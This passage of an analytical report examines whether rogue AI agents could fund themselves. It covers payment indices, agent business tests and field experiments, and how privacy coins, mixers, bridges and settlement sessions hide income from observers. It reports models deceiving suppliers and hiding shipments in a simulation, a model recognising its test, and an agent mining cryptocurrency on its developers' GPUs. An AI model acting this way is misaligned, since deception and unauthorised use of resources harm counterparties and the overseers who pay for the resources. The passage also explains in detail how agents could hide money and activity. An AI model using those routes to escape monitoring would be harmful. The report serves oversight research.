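The estimated value can also rise while payments fall. Between 26 November and 2 December, it rose by 27%, from $59,211 to $74,931, although the number of calls rose by only 4%. Over the same period, the index's count of payments in the previous week fell by 28%, from 639,474 to 459,116. One service, X Pay, made up 69.5% of the later count. Because the index reports these payments as a count, they can't be compared directly with the estimated dollar value.

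That total isn't an upper limit on agent commerce either. Jin and colleagues found $639,049 of x402 payments on Base alone in a month ending in early August, more than eight times as much. Sales may have fallen since then, but the index probably also misses payments to services that it doesn't list or can't measure.

As with x402 generally, many of the sellers may not be agents. The fourth-ranked service, for example, is a shop for the game Clash of Coins. Even if agents ran every service and received the full list price for every call, $74,931 would cover only 214 agents' costs at $350 each per month.

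The number of distinct payers helps check call counts. x402station's *State of x402* (2026) lists one service with 11,263 calls from 35 payers, or about 322 each, and another with 21,857 calls from 6,032 payers, or fewer than four each. The first service could have a few loyal customers, but its call count would also be much easier for one operator to inflate.

#### Sellers and platforms that report settled payments

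Agent402, which sells software tools to agents and runs an index of other sellers, reports 23,671 settled sales to 344 outside buyers in 30 days. It leaves out payments from its own test runs. A seller can exclude these payments more accurately than an outsider because it knows which wallets it controls, but readers have to trust that it excluded all of those wallets. Agent402 reports the number of sales but not their value.

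The platform aibtc has a better design for measuring agent income. *feat(earnings): Phase 3 public read API* (biwasxyz, 2026) describes a public ledger of each agent's earnings over the past week, the past month and its lifetime. The ledger also gives the number of distinct payers and a link to each transfer on the blockchain, so an outsider can check the payments and trace where the money came from. The platform still decides which transfers count as earnings, and it counts tokens with no available price as zero. The ledger doesn't include compute costs, so it can't show whether an agent earns enough to cover them.

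Arch Network's *Leaderboard* publishes trading profits and losses for 23 agents, none of which was in profit. Their combined loss was $18.97, which is too small to show much about whether agents can trade. The results exclude what the agents spent on compute.

### Agents that the records miss or misidentify

No model provider has usage records for an agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight found growing interest in such models on criminal forums. If the agent rents a server, the server company still has a bill, which would show the agent's costs to anyone who knew the customer was an agent.

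If an agent runs on a hacked cloud account, the cloud bill is in the victim's name. SiliconANGLE reports that Google observed suspected activity by an alleged China-linked group that put open-weight models inside other organisations' cloud systems. An agent running on its own hardware might leave only an electricity bill and a record of the hardware purchase.

Spreading usage over many accounts makes each one look small. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with its models between May and July to operators it linked to Alibaba. They used more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. Usage peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, an average of about 860 per account. Anthropic could link the accounts because it hosted them all. If an agent divided its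 work among ten providers, each provider would see only part of it.

Opening many accounts can take little human work. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers using tools that automate registration and phone verification, and other tools that combine many accounts into one service. An agent that spread a $300 monthly bill over 30 accounts would look like 30 customers who each spend $10 a month.

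Records can also list an agent's work under a person's name. Anthropic's sample report for its coding tool lists each day's work under a user's email address, so an agent using a stolen login would appear as the victim. Okta, a login-management company, examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and found 164 unexpired Anthropic login tokens. Misattribution can last for weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a company's stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

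A person could rent a verified account on a freelance platform to an agent. The platform would have accurate records of orders and payouts, but under the name of someone who did none of the work. The payouts would go to that person's bank account, so the agent would have an income only if the person passed the money on.

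## What agents have earned in tests and in the field

Researchers who run an agent themselves know which wallet belongs to it and who pays its bills, so their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether an agent can cover its costs. But many of these researchers leave out the cost of compute when they report sales or profits, so it is unknown whether their agents were profitable.

### A simulated vending business

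In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and tries to make as much money as it can in one simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and stocks the machine, all without human help. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model misses that payment for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

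Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score so far, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from mid-November. Most of the other scores below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Share of the human estimate |
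|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

Every model in the table made a large profit on its $500, and the record has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, the record would reach the human estimate in nearly five years, though a linear projection is unreliable that far ahead.

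The scores may differ from what the same models would earn in a real business. Fable 5.2 identified its task as a test and reproduced details from the paper that describes the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs says avoiding risk explains only part of the model's poor result. A model that treated the money as real might order more.

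Other models may have gained from behaviour that a real supplier could punish by stopping deliveries or going to court. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 made up price histories in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments.

Those three models also operated competing machines at the same location. Their average balance was $11,400 when each ran alone and about $8,850 when they competed, a fall of 22% with only three sellers. Copies of one agent in the same market would probably reduce each other's income in the same way.

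The cost of compute is less certain. Andon Labs says a run produces 60 to 100 million output tokens. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test, lists a price of $100 per million output tokens among the terms in the model's instructions. At that price, a year's output would cost $6,000 to $10,000. The balances in the table are already net of this charge if the simulation deducts it. If not, subtracting it would leave Gemini 4 Carbon with a profit of roughly $6,000 to $10,000 and Fable 5.2 with anything from a $900 loss to a $3,100 profit.

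The bill would be different at a real provider's prices, and it would also include the text the agent reads. Even with a realistic bill, the test couldn't show that a model has paid for itself, because the customers are simulated. It does show that models have become much better at running a small business.

### Real shops

In the first phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic had its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model run a small, real shop for employees in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, under the name Claudius. The model was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their cost. The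 shop lost money even before compute costs were included.

The second phase went better. Anthropic used more powerful models, gave Claudius software to keep track of customers, and added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. According to The Decoder, the business became profitable, though legal problems and customers who manipulated the AI remained serious obstacles.

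An agent's net income depends on its compute costs as well as the shop's profit on snacks. If a machine makes $100 a week after paying for stock and Claude's calls cost $150, the agent loses $50. Anthropic's profit chart covers the shop's trading, and without the compute bill we can't tell whether Claudius could have paid for itself. People also had to stock the machines, and an agent with no employer would have to pay for that labour.

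The customers were also unusual, because many of the Anthropic employees who used the shop probably did so because it was an interesting experiment in their office. An agent that rented a machine in a train station couldn't rely on that interest. Under the tracing rule from the earlier logo example, the employees still count as ordinary customers if they spend their own wages.

An agent running a shop can do worse when its customers are strangers. In December 2025, Anthropic and The Wall Street Journal gave one Claude agent $1,000 to run a kiosk in the newspaper's offices and made another its chief executive. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year with about $8,000.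 Newer models explain some of that difference, but the simulation also had no journalists trying to get items for free.

Andon Labs has since moved on to AI-run stores, cafés and radio stations. In *Vending-Bench*, its co-founder Petersson (2026) explains how their operating records can become repeatable tests. It is unknown whether these businesses are profitable after compute costs.

### Freelance jobs

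The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that can be sold over the internet, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

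The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1% of jobs, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. When the index behind these figures launched eight months earlier, the best agent completed 2.5%.

The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600, but Scale AI, which helped to build the index, gives a median value of $200. A few expensive projects therefore make up much of the total. Fable 5's successes would be worth about $23,000 at the average price, or about $7,700 at the median. Nobody paid Fable 5 for this work, which it did as part of a test.

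The automation rate takes no account of compute, but Stakenborg's estimates from early 2026 give a rough idea of the bill. The median project takes a human about 11.5 hours. At her 80 model calls per hour of human work, an agent would need 920 calls for each attempt. If a client pays $200 for 16.1% of attempts and nothing for the rest, the average attempt brings in $32. The result depends on where in her range of 2 to 55 cents the price of a call falls:

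| Cost per call | Compute per attempt | Compute per accepted job | Average profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $18 | $114 | $14 |
| 22 cents (her central estimate) | $202 | $1,257 | −$170 |
| 55 cents | $506 | $3,143 | −$474 |

The agent breaks even at 3.5 cents a call. A 60% fall in token prices, like the one Nvidia described for the months after May, would lower the central estimate to about 9 cents, still above break-even.

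An agent would waste less if it could predict which jobs it would do well. But even if every attempt succeeded, the compute would cost $202, more than the $200 fee. Low freelance pay is part of the problem. A $200 job that takes 11.5 hours pays about $17 an hour, while Stakenborg assumed that agents would compete with humans who charge $150 an hour. Her case that agents can undercut people on short jobs is much weaker at the lower wage, unless the agents use very cheap models.

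The index also gives agents their jobs, so they don't have to find work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession's work. Freelancers have to find clients, agree with them on the work and persuade them to pay, and an agent's income depends on those steps as much as on the quality of its work.

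OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, from February 2025, is now mostly of historical interest. It used more than 1,400 freelance coding jobs worth $1 million in total, and the best model at the time completed about $400,000 worth. That sum was also notional, since no client paid it.

### Trading

Trading requires no clients, but most of the agents described here did not profit from it. In late 2025, a live contest called Alpha Arena gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade crypto. Two made money, and the other four lost roughly 30% or more. None of the 23 agents on Arch Network's leaderboard, described earlier, was in profit either. Results from a contest that lasts a few weeks mostly reflect luck, and the winners' net income is unknown without their compute bills.

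Good traders also need capital. An agent that starts with $600 and makes a 20% return earns $120, about a third of one month's running costs in the earlier examples.

Researchers have also run tests to estimate how much agents could steal by exploiting flawed smart contracts, and some totals are in the millions of dollars. The tests use copies of a blockchain, so no agent received the money.

### Agents launched to pay their own way

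Some developers have built agents meant to support themselves. One is Automaton, open-source software from Sigil Wen's company Conway. Wen describes an automaton as an agent that runs continuously, improves and copies itself, and needs no human operator. The design rule is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing."

In February 2026, Wen claimed that thousands of these agents were already running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him. The agents reportedly competed to make money from prediction markets and online software, and some used up $1,000 of server credits within minutes. The credits are evidence of spending, and would count as external revenue only if the agents had earned the money to buy them.

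Wen stands to gain from a high number because Conway also rents out the servers that automatons use. A count of running agents also includes those still running on their seed money, so it can't show how many survived on their own. A later count could still include agents whose owners keep adding money, because the design rule doesn't specify who pays. For example, if 950 of 1,000 agents run out of money and owners keep topping up 40 others, 50 agents are still running but only ten support themselves.

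#### Six agents with $600 each

A small Japanese experiment provides much better evidence. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents $600 each in spring 2026 and no task except to keep themselves going. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on a small open model. Every model call reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that spent it all counted as dead.

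People helped the agents a good deal by creating accounts, repairing faults and adding tools that the agents asked for. They also lengthened the time between wake-ups, because the first agent, sami, had early on been set to wake every five minutes and had used up most of its daily budget overnight.

None of the six earned enough to keep going before its money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. No agent earned income without an assigned task until day 85, in mid-June, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays. At that price, sami would have had to sell three books a day to replace the allowance.

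Sami also published its own accounts. Its blog post *79 days, $2370 spent, $50 earned* (samiopenlife) attributes the $50 to a single contract to build a bot in the second week. The researchers call the later $5 sale the first income from outside any assigned task, so people had presumably arranged the contract. Even with the $50, sami's net income was −$2,320 and its self-funding ratio was 0.02.

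The reported spending of $2,370 is more than double the roughly $1,050 that the paper's figures allow for, counting the initial $600 and about a month of allowance. Either people added more money or the blog includes costs that didn't come out of sami's budget. This hardly affects the conclusion, since sami would have fallen far short of covering even $1,050.

The failures listed on the blog help explain why. One writing platform banned sami after about 30 days of posting, and another suspended its account. A job market for agents rejected every bid it made, and it got no work from a site where it offered its services. Masumori and colleagues describe the same problem across the group. Phone checks and tests meant to keep out bots are designed for human users, and an agent can't easily get an identity or a wallet without help.

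The researchers also blame the agents' own limits. Models are much worse at finding problems worth solving for their own survival than at solving problems they are given. In late April the researchers removed an instruction that told the agents not to seek self-preservation or resources. The agents then began to do much more without prompting, but their income didn't rise to match, so the extra activity was not a sign of financial success.

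Enterprise DNA's later article, *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, says that five of the agents died out while sami survived and supported itself. In the researchers' own account, which runs to mid-June, all six agents depended on the allowance. Sami's finances could have improved afterwards, but Enterprise DNA sells AI agents and admits that its sample size is one. Verifying the claim would require a record of sami's later sales and bills.

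The experiment is limited evidence about rogue agents. It included only six agents, the researchers kept changing the software, and newer models might do better. The agents were also fairly honest and openly presented themselves as AI. An agent willing to use a false identity could get past some of the barriers that stopped sami.

#### An agent's survey of other agents

In *agent economy report*, published in February 2026, the AI agent mycel surveyed its competitors and found evidence of revenue at only two of more than 27 registered agents. One, crustymacx, sold trading signals for 10 to 25 cents a call and made an estimated $10 to $50 a month. The other, daimon111, made an estimated $50 to $200 a month from trading fees on its token, which may not count as sales.

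Most of the others had less than $100 and spent 30 cents to $1 a day, or $9 to $30 a month, much less than the $350-a-month agent in earlier examples. If crustymacx had similar costs, its self-funding ratio was between 0.3 and 5.6, so it may have covered them. An agent at the low end of that range could keep itself running on $10 a month, or about 40 sales at 25 cents each, but it would have little left to pay for copies of itself.

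The survey is weak evidence because its figures are estimates and its author had its own token and services to promote. Agents also sometimes report false results, one of the incident types in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), an audit of publicly reported failures by AI agents. Someone could check crustymacx's revenue against its x402 payments and trace where the buyers' money came from. Until then, the survey's low numbers are at least consistent with the x402 records, in which most sellers earned very little.

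#### Who sets the terms

Some survival experiments leave the money under a person's control. Dutch AI Agency runs a group of agents that wake every 30 minutes and look for ways to make their money last longer. The private key to their wallet is on one laptop, so anyone with the laptop could take whatever the agents earned. A human operator can also message all of them at once. Whether the agents are profitable is unknown.

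The terms of a test can also make survival harder. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* starts with an agent that has 10 million tokens and gets another million for every $100 it pays. If the market price is $10 per million tokens, as in an earlier example, this agent pays ten times that. It could fail the test and still be able to support itself with an ordinary API account. The markup works like a 90% tax, so whoever set such terms could grow rich from agents that never had enough money to copy themselves.

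### Mining and unauthorised access

*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces Alibaba's ROME model, gives a first-hand account of the case mentioned earlier, in which an agent mined cryptocurrency without instructions. It reports that GPUs meant for training were used for mining instead. This happened while the developers were training agents by trial and reward, and they learned of it from security monitoring, not from the training results.

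The paper is good evidence that the mining happened, since its authors had little reason to invent something so embarrassing. The mining took computing power away from training and raised the company's costs. Mining software sends its rewards to an address, so the agent had an income only if it controlled that address. To count as self-funding, it would also have had to spend the coins on its own running costs.

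Mining on someone else's GPUs could still be worth it for a rogue agent. Someone who rents an H100 at $2.74 an hour has to earn at least that much from mining to break even, while an agent that pays nothing for the GPU profits from any amount. The agent could earn more by using the stolen GPU for paid work, but then it would need customers.

Unauthorised access doesn't have to involve income. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* recreates several types of reported incident, including ones in which an agent deletes data, sends it out or pays the wrong target. A mistaken payment costs the owner money, but it is income for the agent only if the agent controls the receiving address. The recreations use fake credentials and local files in place of real accounts, so they test how models behave and can't show where money went in the original cases. It isn't clear that any of the unauthorised-access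 incidents of 2026 brought an agent money.

None of these tests and projects produced a confirmed case of a self-funding rogue agent. The OpenLife researchers could stop any of their agents, and the ROME agent was running on its developers' machines when they caught it.

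## What privacy coins, mixers, bridges and private ledgers hide

Researchers who run an agent can see all its money, but an outsider who traces payments often loses the trail. Some cryptocurrencies conceal who pays whom, and some services pool many people's money or keep accounts of their own outside any blockchain. Many users have ordinary reasons for this, such as not wanting every customer to see their bank balance. Each route hides something different:

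| Route | What an observer still sees | What the observer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Monero | That a payment happened, and when | Payer, recipient and amount |
| Mixer or shielded pool | Money entering and leaving, and the pool's total | Which deposit paid for which withdrawal |
| Bridge | One payment on each blockchain | Often, the link between the two |
| Exchange account | Deposits and withdrawals | Trades and transfers inside the exchange |
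| Payment session | Deposit, settled totals and refund | Individual purchases and their timing |

### Monero and shielded Zcash

When someone spends a Monero coin, the ledger lists a "ring" of 16 possible coins, of which 15 are decoys. It also hides the amount, and every payment goes to a new one-time address. As a result, an observer who knows the address an agent gives its customers still can't add up what the agent received.

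*An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability* (2018) found that most rings were traceable before Monero set a minimum ring size, but that only a small fraction of those created since 2017 were.

*Monero Traceability Heuristics* (Hammad and Victor, 2024) tested newer tracing rules on Monero's whole history up to October 2023. The most productive rule exploits a software bug. A coin becomes spendable when it is 10 blocks old, but for about four years popular wallet software never picked decoys of that age. So if one coin in a ring was 10 blocks old, it was probably the real one. The rule identified 1.37 million spent coins. On a test network, where the researchers knew which coins were really spent, it was right in all but two of 92,954 cases. On the real network, they could directly confirm only three of the 1.37 million. Developers fixed the bug in April 2023, so the rule is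 little help with newer payments.

Some of the accuracy figures are easy to misread. One rule, for coins paid out by a mining pool, has a reported precision of 94.6%, yet it chose the wrong coin in all 142 cases the researchers could check. The figure is high because it counts every coin in a ring, so a rule that picks the wrong coin out of 16 mislabels two and still gets credit for the other 14.

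Even with all the rules combined, the average ring still had more than 14 plausible coins in October 2023, far too many to estimate anyone's income. Monero's developers also plan to replace rings with a system that would raise the number of possible coins from 16 to 100 million, according to *Full-Chain Membership Proofs Development* (Parker, 2024). The change had no activation date in October 2026, EconoTimes reported in *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures*.

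Zcash's shielded pools hide who owns the money inside them but not the total amount. A network upgrade on 5 November 2026 shut the oldest pool with about 12,224 ZEC still in it, according to The Block's *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet* (2026). That was worth about $15.3 million at the next day's price. The public total doesn't show whether the money belonged to ten people or ten thousand, and it doesn't change when a customer pays an agent inside the pool.

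### Mixers

Tornado Cash is a mixer built from smart contracts. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, and later withdraws it to another address by proving that one of the deposits is theirs, without revealing which one. Researchers can't match equal deposits to withdrawals by amount, as *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) explains, so they look for traces in how people behave.

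*Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) examines about 416,000 withdrawals from the mixer on three blockchains up to August 2024. The researchers linked 5.1% to 12.6% of withdrawals to deposits because the same address made both, or because the two addresses had also paid each other directly. A looser rule, which pairs each deposit with the next withdrawal, raised the share to as much as 34.7%, but it could match two strangers who used the mixer a minute apart. Statistical tests showed that the matches as a whole were very unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers had no list of true pairs, so they couldn't measure how many individual matches were right.

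Railgun, a shielded pool on Ethereum and three other networks, accepts deposits of any size and lets users pay one another inside the pool. Users had deposited about $5.06 billion by May 2026. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (Huseynov, Shahzaib et al., 2026) links 17.65% of 47,596 ether withdrawals on Ethereum to a deposit. It treats only the links based on a reused address as certain, and these cover 6.10% of withdrawals. About a quarter of the users who reused an address had to, because Railgun makes a blocklisted depositor withdraw to the original address.

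The researchers also searched for groups of deposits that add up to a withdrawal. In the median case, this removed 3.42 bits of anonymity, equivalent to narrowing 10,000 equally likely deposits to about 930. That would help an investigator who has other evidence, but it doesn't identify anyone by itself.

Even if an observer can link an agent's deposits to its withdrawals with certainty, the link doesn't reveal the agent's income. Suppose an agent deposits $100 in Railgun, receives $300 there from a customer, and withdraws $400 to its original address. The observer can see that $300 more came out than went in, but the extra $300 could be from a sale, a gift or a deposit the agent made from a second address.

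The users researchers can link may also be unrepresentative. Half of those who reused an address withdrew within a day, while money stays in the pool for about six months on average. So the success rates probably overstate how often anyone could trace an agent that was trying to hide.

### Bridges between blockchains

An agent that earns USDC on Base may need to pay a bill on Solana. It sends the money to a bridge, which takes the deposit on Base and pays out on Solana, so neither ledger contains the whole transfer.

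An observer who fails to link a bridge deposit to the matching withdrawal can mistake an agent's own money for revenue. If an agent earns $400 on Base and bridges $300 of it to Solana for a $1 fee, the observer could count the $299 that arrives as new revenue and put the total at $699.

*SoK*, a survey by Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2026), explains that analysts' ability to link the two sides of a transfer depends mostly on what the bridge records. Some bridges write the same identifier on both ledgers. Jigsaw, a 2024 study, relied mainly on such identifiers and matched 99.8% of about 80 million transactions on 13 bridges. Without an identifier, analysts compare times, amounts and addresses. A study of transfers between Ethereum and Polygon matched only 67.55% of withdrawals of ordinary tokens, the type that includes USDC, because they look like other transfers on the ledger. Users could also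 collect their money at any time, so the search had to cover more than six days, compared with 24 minutes for deposits.

Only 22 of the 131 bridges surveyed in *Bridging the Opacity* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) consistently let the public look up where a transfer went. The paper's tool uses a language model to work out, from a bridge's public documentation and sample transactions, where the bridge leaves evidence of transfers. It recovered 92.5% of 54,578 known transaction pairs on seven bridges, including transfers to and from Bitcoin and Solana. An earlier tool, described in *Track and Trace* (2025), had an F1 score of 91.75% when tested on about 29,000 pairs from 12 bridges. F1 combines missed pairs and false matches in one number.

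Both tests used the bridges' own lookup services as the source of correct answers, so they don't measure how well the tools work on bridges that publish nothing. The lookup services are also incomplete. When Lin and colleagues checked 1,988 transfers on one bridge, the official service failed to return 1,856 of them.

The direction of a transfer also affects how easily it can be traced. When the right payment was among the candidates, Lin and colleagues' tool identified it for 98% of transfers from Ethereum to Solana but only 85% of transfers from Solana to Ethereum, which leave less public evidence. Matches based on time and amount were also fragile. Adding 16 payments of the same amount to the candidates cut the tool's success on Ethereum-to-Solana transfers without firm evidence from 96% to 10%, but didn't affect matches based on identifiers.

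These rates affect how an analyst should read an inflow with no known source. An unmatched transfer deserves a closer look if the method matches 99.8% of a bridge's transfers, but is unremarkable if the method misses a third of them, as on Polygon.

### Exchange accounts

An exchange account breaks the trail more completely than most bridges. The agent can trade its deposit, pay another customer of the same exchange or leave the money there for months. Withdrawals come from a wallet that all customers share. Zheng and colleagues say that a trail therefore often stops at the exchange's deposit address. Centralised bridges cause a similar problem because the ledgers show only separate deposits and withdrawals, according to *Heterogeneous Cross-Chain Transaction Tracing for Solana Bridges via Candidate-Set Selective Decision* (2026).

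Instant exchanges, which swap one coin for another without keeping a balance for the customer, are easier to trace because each deposit usually leads to one payout within minutes. One study in the survey used addresses, amounts and times to match deposits with payouts, and reports about 194,000 pairs and match rates of 80.8% to 91.9%. Studies define a correct match differently, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those for bridges.

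### Payment sessions that settle only totals

Agents also make purchases that never reach the ledger individually, simply because it is cheaper. The payment company Stripe and the blockchain start-up Tempo designed the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), whose launch Fortune (2026) covered. MPP's *Sessions* describes how an agent can pay one seller for thousands of small requests:

1. The agent deposits a stablecoin in a reserve on the blockchain.
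2. With each request, it signs a voucher for the total it has agreed to pay so far.
3. The seller checks each voucher and keeps the latest one, all off the blockchain.
4. From time to time, the seller submits the latest voucher and collects what it is owed.
5. When the session closes, the agent gets back whatever it hasn't spent.

Suppose an agent deposits $10 and buys 80,000 tokens of text from an AI model at $0.000025 each, the price in MPP's example. The ledger shows a $10 deposit, a $2 payment and an $8 refund. An observer can't tell whether the agent made one call or 500. Someone who counts the deposit as spending gets a figure five times the actual amount.

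The settled total and the two addresses are still public, so sessions hide much less about income than Monero does. The main problem is delay, since the seller decides when to settle. If an agent sells $300 of data in June and collects the money in July, its June income on the ledger is zero.

An observer can put limits on the missing amount, because vouchers can't be worth more than the buyer has deposited. If an agent has collected $120 this month from sessions it opened this month, and those sessions have $80 left in reserve, it has earned between $120 and $200 from them.

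Sessions distort payment counts more. Dune counts each settlement on the blockchain as one payment, so a thousand one-cent purchases through x402 would appear as 1,000 payments, while the same purchases in one session could appear as a single payment of $10. If sellers switched from x402 to sessions, the number of payments could fall sharply without any fall in revenue. Tests that use the time and size of each purchase to identify fake customers would also have far less data. Sessions on Stellar, another blockchain, can also settle all of a buyer's payments in one transaction, so the problem isn't limited to Tempo.

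### Estimates of illicit use

Zheng and colleagues cite the largest current estimate, a 2025 finding by the analytics firm Elliptic that more than $21.8 billion of illicit and high-risk money had moved through bridges, decentralised exchanges and swap services that don't check identity. Lin and colleagues put all bridge traffic at about $15 billion a month. Dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give the criminal share of bridge traffic, because Elliptic's total isn't for a single month, includes exchanges as well as bridges, and counts "high-risk" money, some of which may be legal. The total also doesn't separate AI agents from people.

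Such totals usually change after publication, because analysts can count only the addresses they have identified. Suppose they publish a figure of $40 million for 2025. During 2026 they identify more criminal addresses that received $25 million in 2025, so the 2025 figure rises to $65 million. Their first figure for 2026 is $50 million. Crime seems to have fallen by 23% if they compare this with the revised 2025 figure, but risen by 25% if they compare it with the first 2025 figure. The second comparison is fairer, though it still assumes that analysts find new addresses at the same rate each year. Totals can also fall if analysts find that they wrongly labelled an address as criminal.

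### Why measured income can fall while true income rises

The same problem applies to agents. If agents earn a true total of $T$ and a share $h$ of it takes routes that an observer can't follow, the measured total is

$$M = T(1-h)$$

Suppose the agents' income grows, but more of them move to hidden routes:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| True income | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Hidden share | 20% | 60% |
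| Measured income | $80,000 | $60,000 |

True income rises by half, while measured income falls by a quarter.

Some evidence suggests that people with something to hide change routes when a record becomes risky. The instant exchange ShapeShift once published its swaps, and researchers used them for tracing. A study described in Zheng and colleagues' survey found that addresses linked to phishing and hacking made their last swaps the day before ShapeShift's identity checks became mandatory. The record does not show whether their owners stopped or moved elsewhere.

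An agent's actual income is therefore at least as high as its measured income, as long as the measurement includes only external revenue and doesn't count money again when the agent moves it across a bridge.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

The capture-recapture method, described earlier for lists of registered agents, uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many agents are on neither. Suppose each agent has one wallet, and one list has 200 wallets, another has 150, and 30 are on both.

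$$N \approx \frac{200 \times 150}{30} = 1{,}000$$

The second list includes 30 of the 200 wallets on the first, or 15%. If it also includes 15% of all agent wallets, its 150 entries imply a total of 1,000. The two lists contain 320 different wallets, so 680 would be missing. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone gives the total a 95% range of roughly 700 to 1,260.

Now suppose another 2,000 agents use hidden routes and never appear on either list. These agents don't change the lists or their overlap, however many there are, so the estimate is still 1,000 when the true number is 3,000.

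The estimate would still be far too low if the lists included a few of the hidden agents. If each list independently included 1% of the 2,000 hidden agents, the lists would grow to 220 and 170, with an overlap of about 30, and the estimate would rise to only about 1,240. With a third list, researchers could detect that some agents are harder to find than others, but they couldn't count agents missing from all three lists.

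The estimate can also be too high. If an agent appears under a different wallet on each list and the analyst doesn't connect them, the overlap looks too small. Missing ten of the 30 matches would raise the estimate to 1,500. The safest minimum is the 320 wallets already found, provided the labels are right and no agent appears twice.

### Flows into hidden services as a substitute

Deposits into mixers and shielded pools are public, but they are a poor measure of the income that an observer can't see, because a deposit moves money that somebody already has and most depositors are presumably people. Railgun paid out an average of about 320 ether a day, so a population of rogue agents that withdrew three ether a day would raise the total by only about 1%, which an observer would struggle to notice among ordinary changes in use.

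Legal changes can affect these totals much more. Huseynov and colleagues report that use of Tornado Cash dropped sharply after the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A drop in use like that gives no information about how much its users were earning.

An observer can learn more by following a fixed group of wallets over time. Suppose a set of suspected agent wallets sent 5% of their income into mixers and shielded pools in January and 40% in July. The observer still can't tell what happened to the money, but has good reason not to treat a fall in the group's visible balances as a loss. The number of wallets that changed also matters, because one operator moving a large balance could cause the whole rise.

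### Where hidden money comes back into view

An agent with hidden money still has to pay for compute. If it withdraws from a mixer and pays a server company in USDC, an observer who knows the company's address can see the payment. Such payments show the minimum the agent had available. For example, a group of wallets that pays $20,000 a month for servers must have had at least $240,000 over a year. They don't show how much the agent earned, because the money could have come from a backer or theft rather than from customers.

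An observer could learn more by comparing what agents deposited in a pool with what they withdrew. If a family of agents deposited $5,000 in Railgun and withdrew $12,000, the extra $7,000 came from payments inside the pool, gains on its holdings there, or deposits that the observer missed. But this requires reliably linking both deposits and withdrawals to the family, and Huseynov and colleagues could link fewer than a fifth of withdrawals.

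Money that leaves through an exchange may be easier to investigate. The ledger shows the deposit, and a legal order could reveal who holds the account and where the money went next. An investigator would then have to work out whether that person controls the agent, works for it, or is an ordinary customer who values privacy.

Some hidden money never becomes visible again. An agent that earns Monero can pay a server company that accepts it without making a readable transfer on a public ledger. Only the company's billing records would show what the agent spent.

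## Rogue agents' income within legitimate agent commerce

Companies and individuals now give AI agents money to shop, buy data and trade, and many of these payments look the same as a rogue agent's would. A rogue agent whose payments resemble these doesn't need a privacy coin to avoid attention. As legitimate use grows, a fixed number of rogue agents makes up a smaller share of the total and becomes harder to identify.

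### How legitimate agents pay

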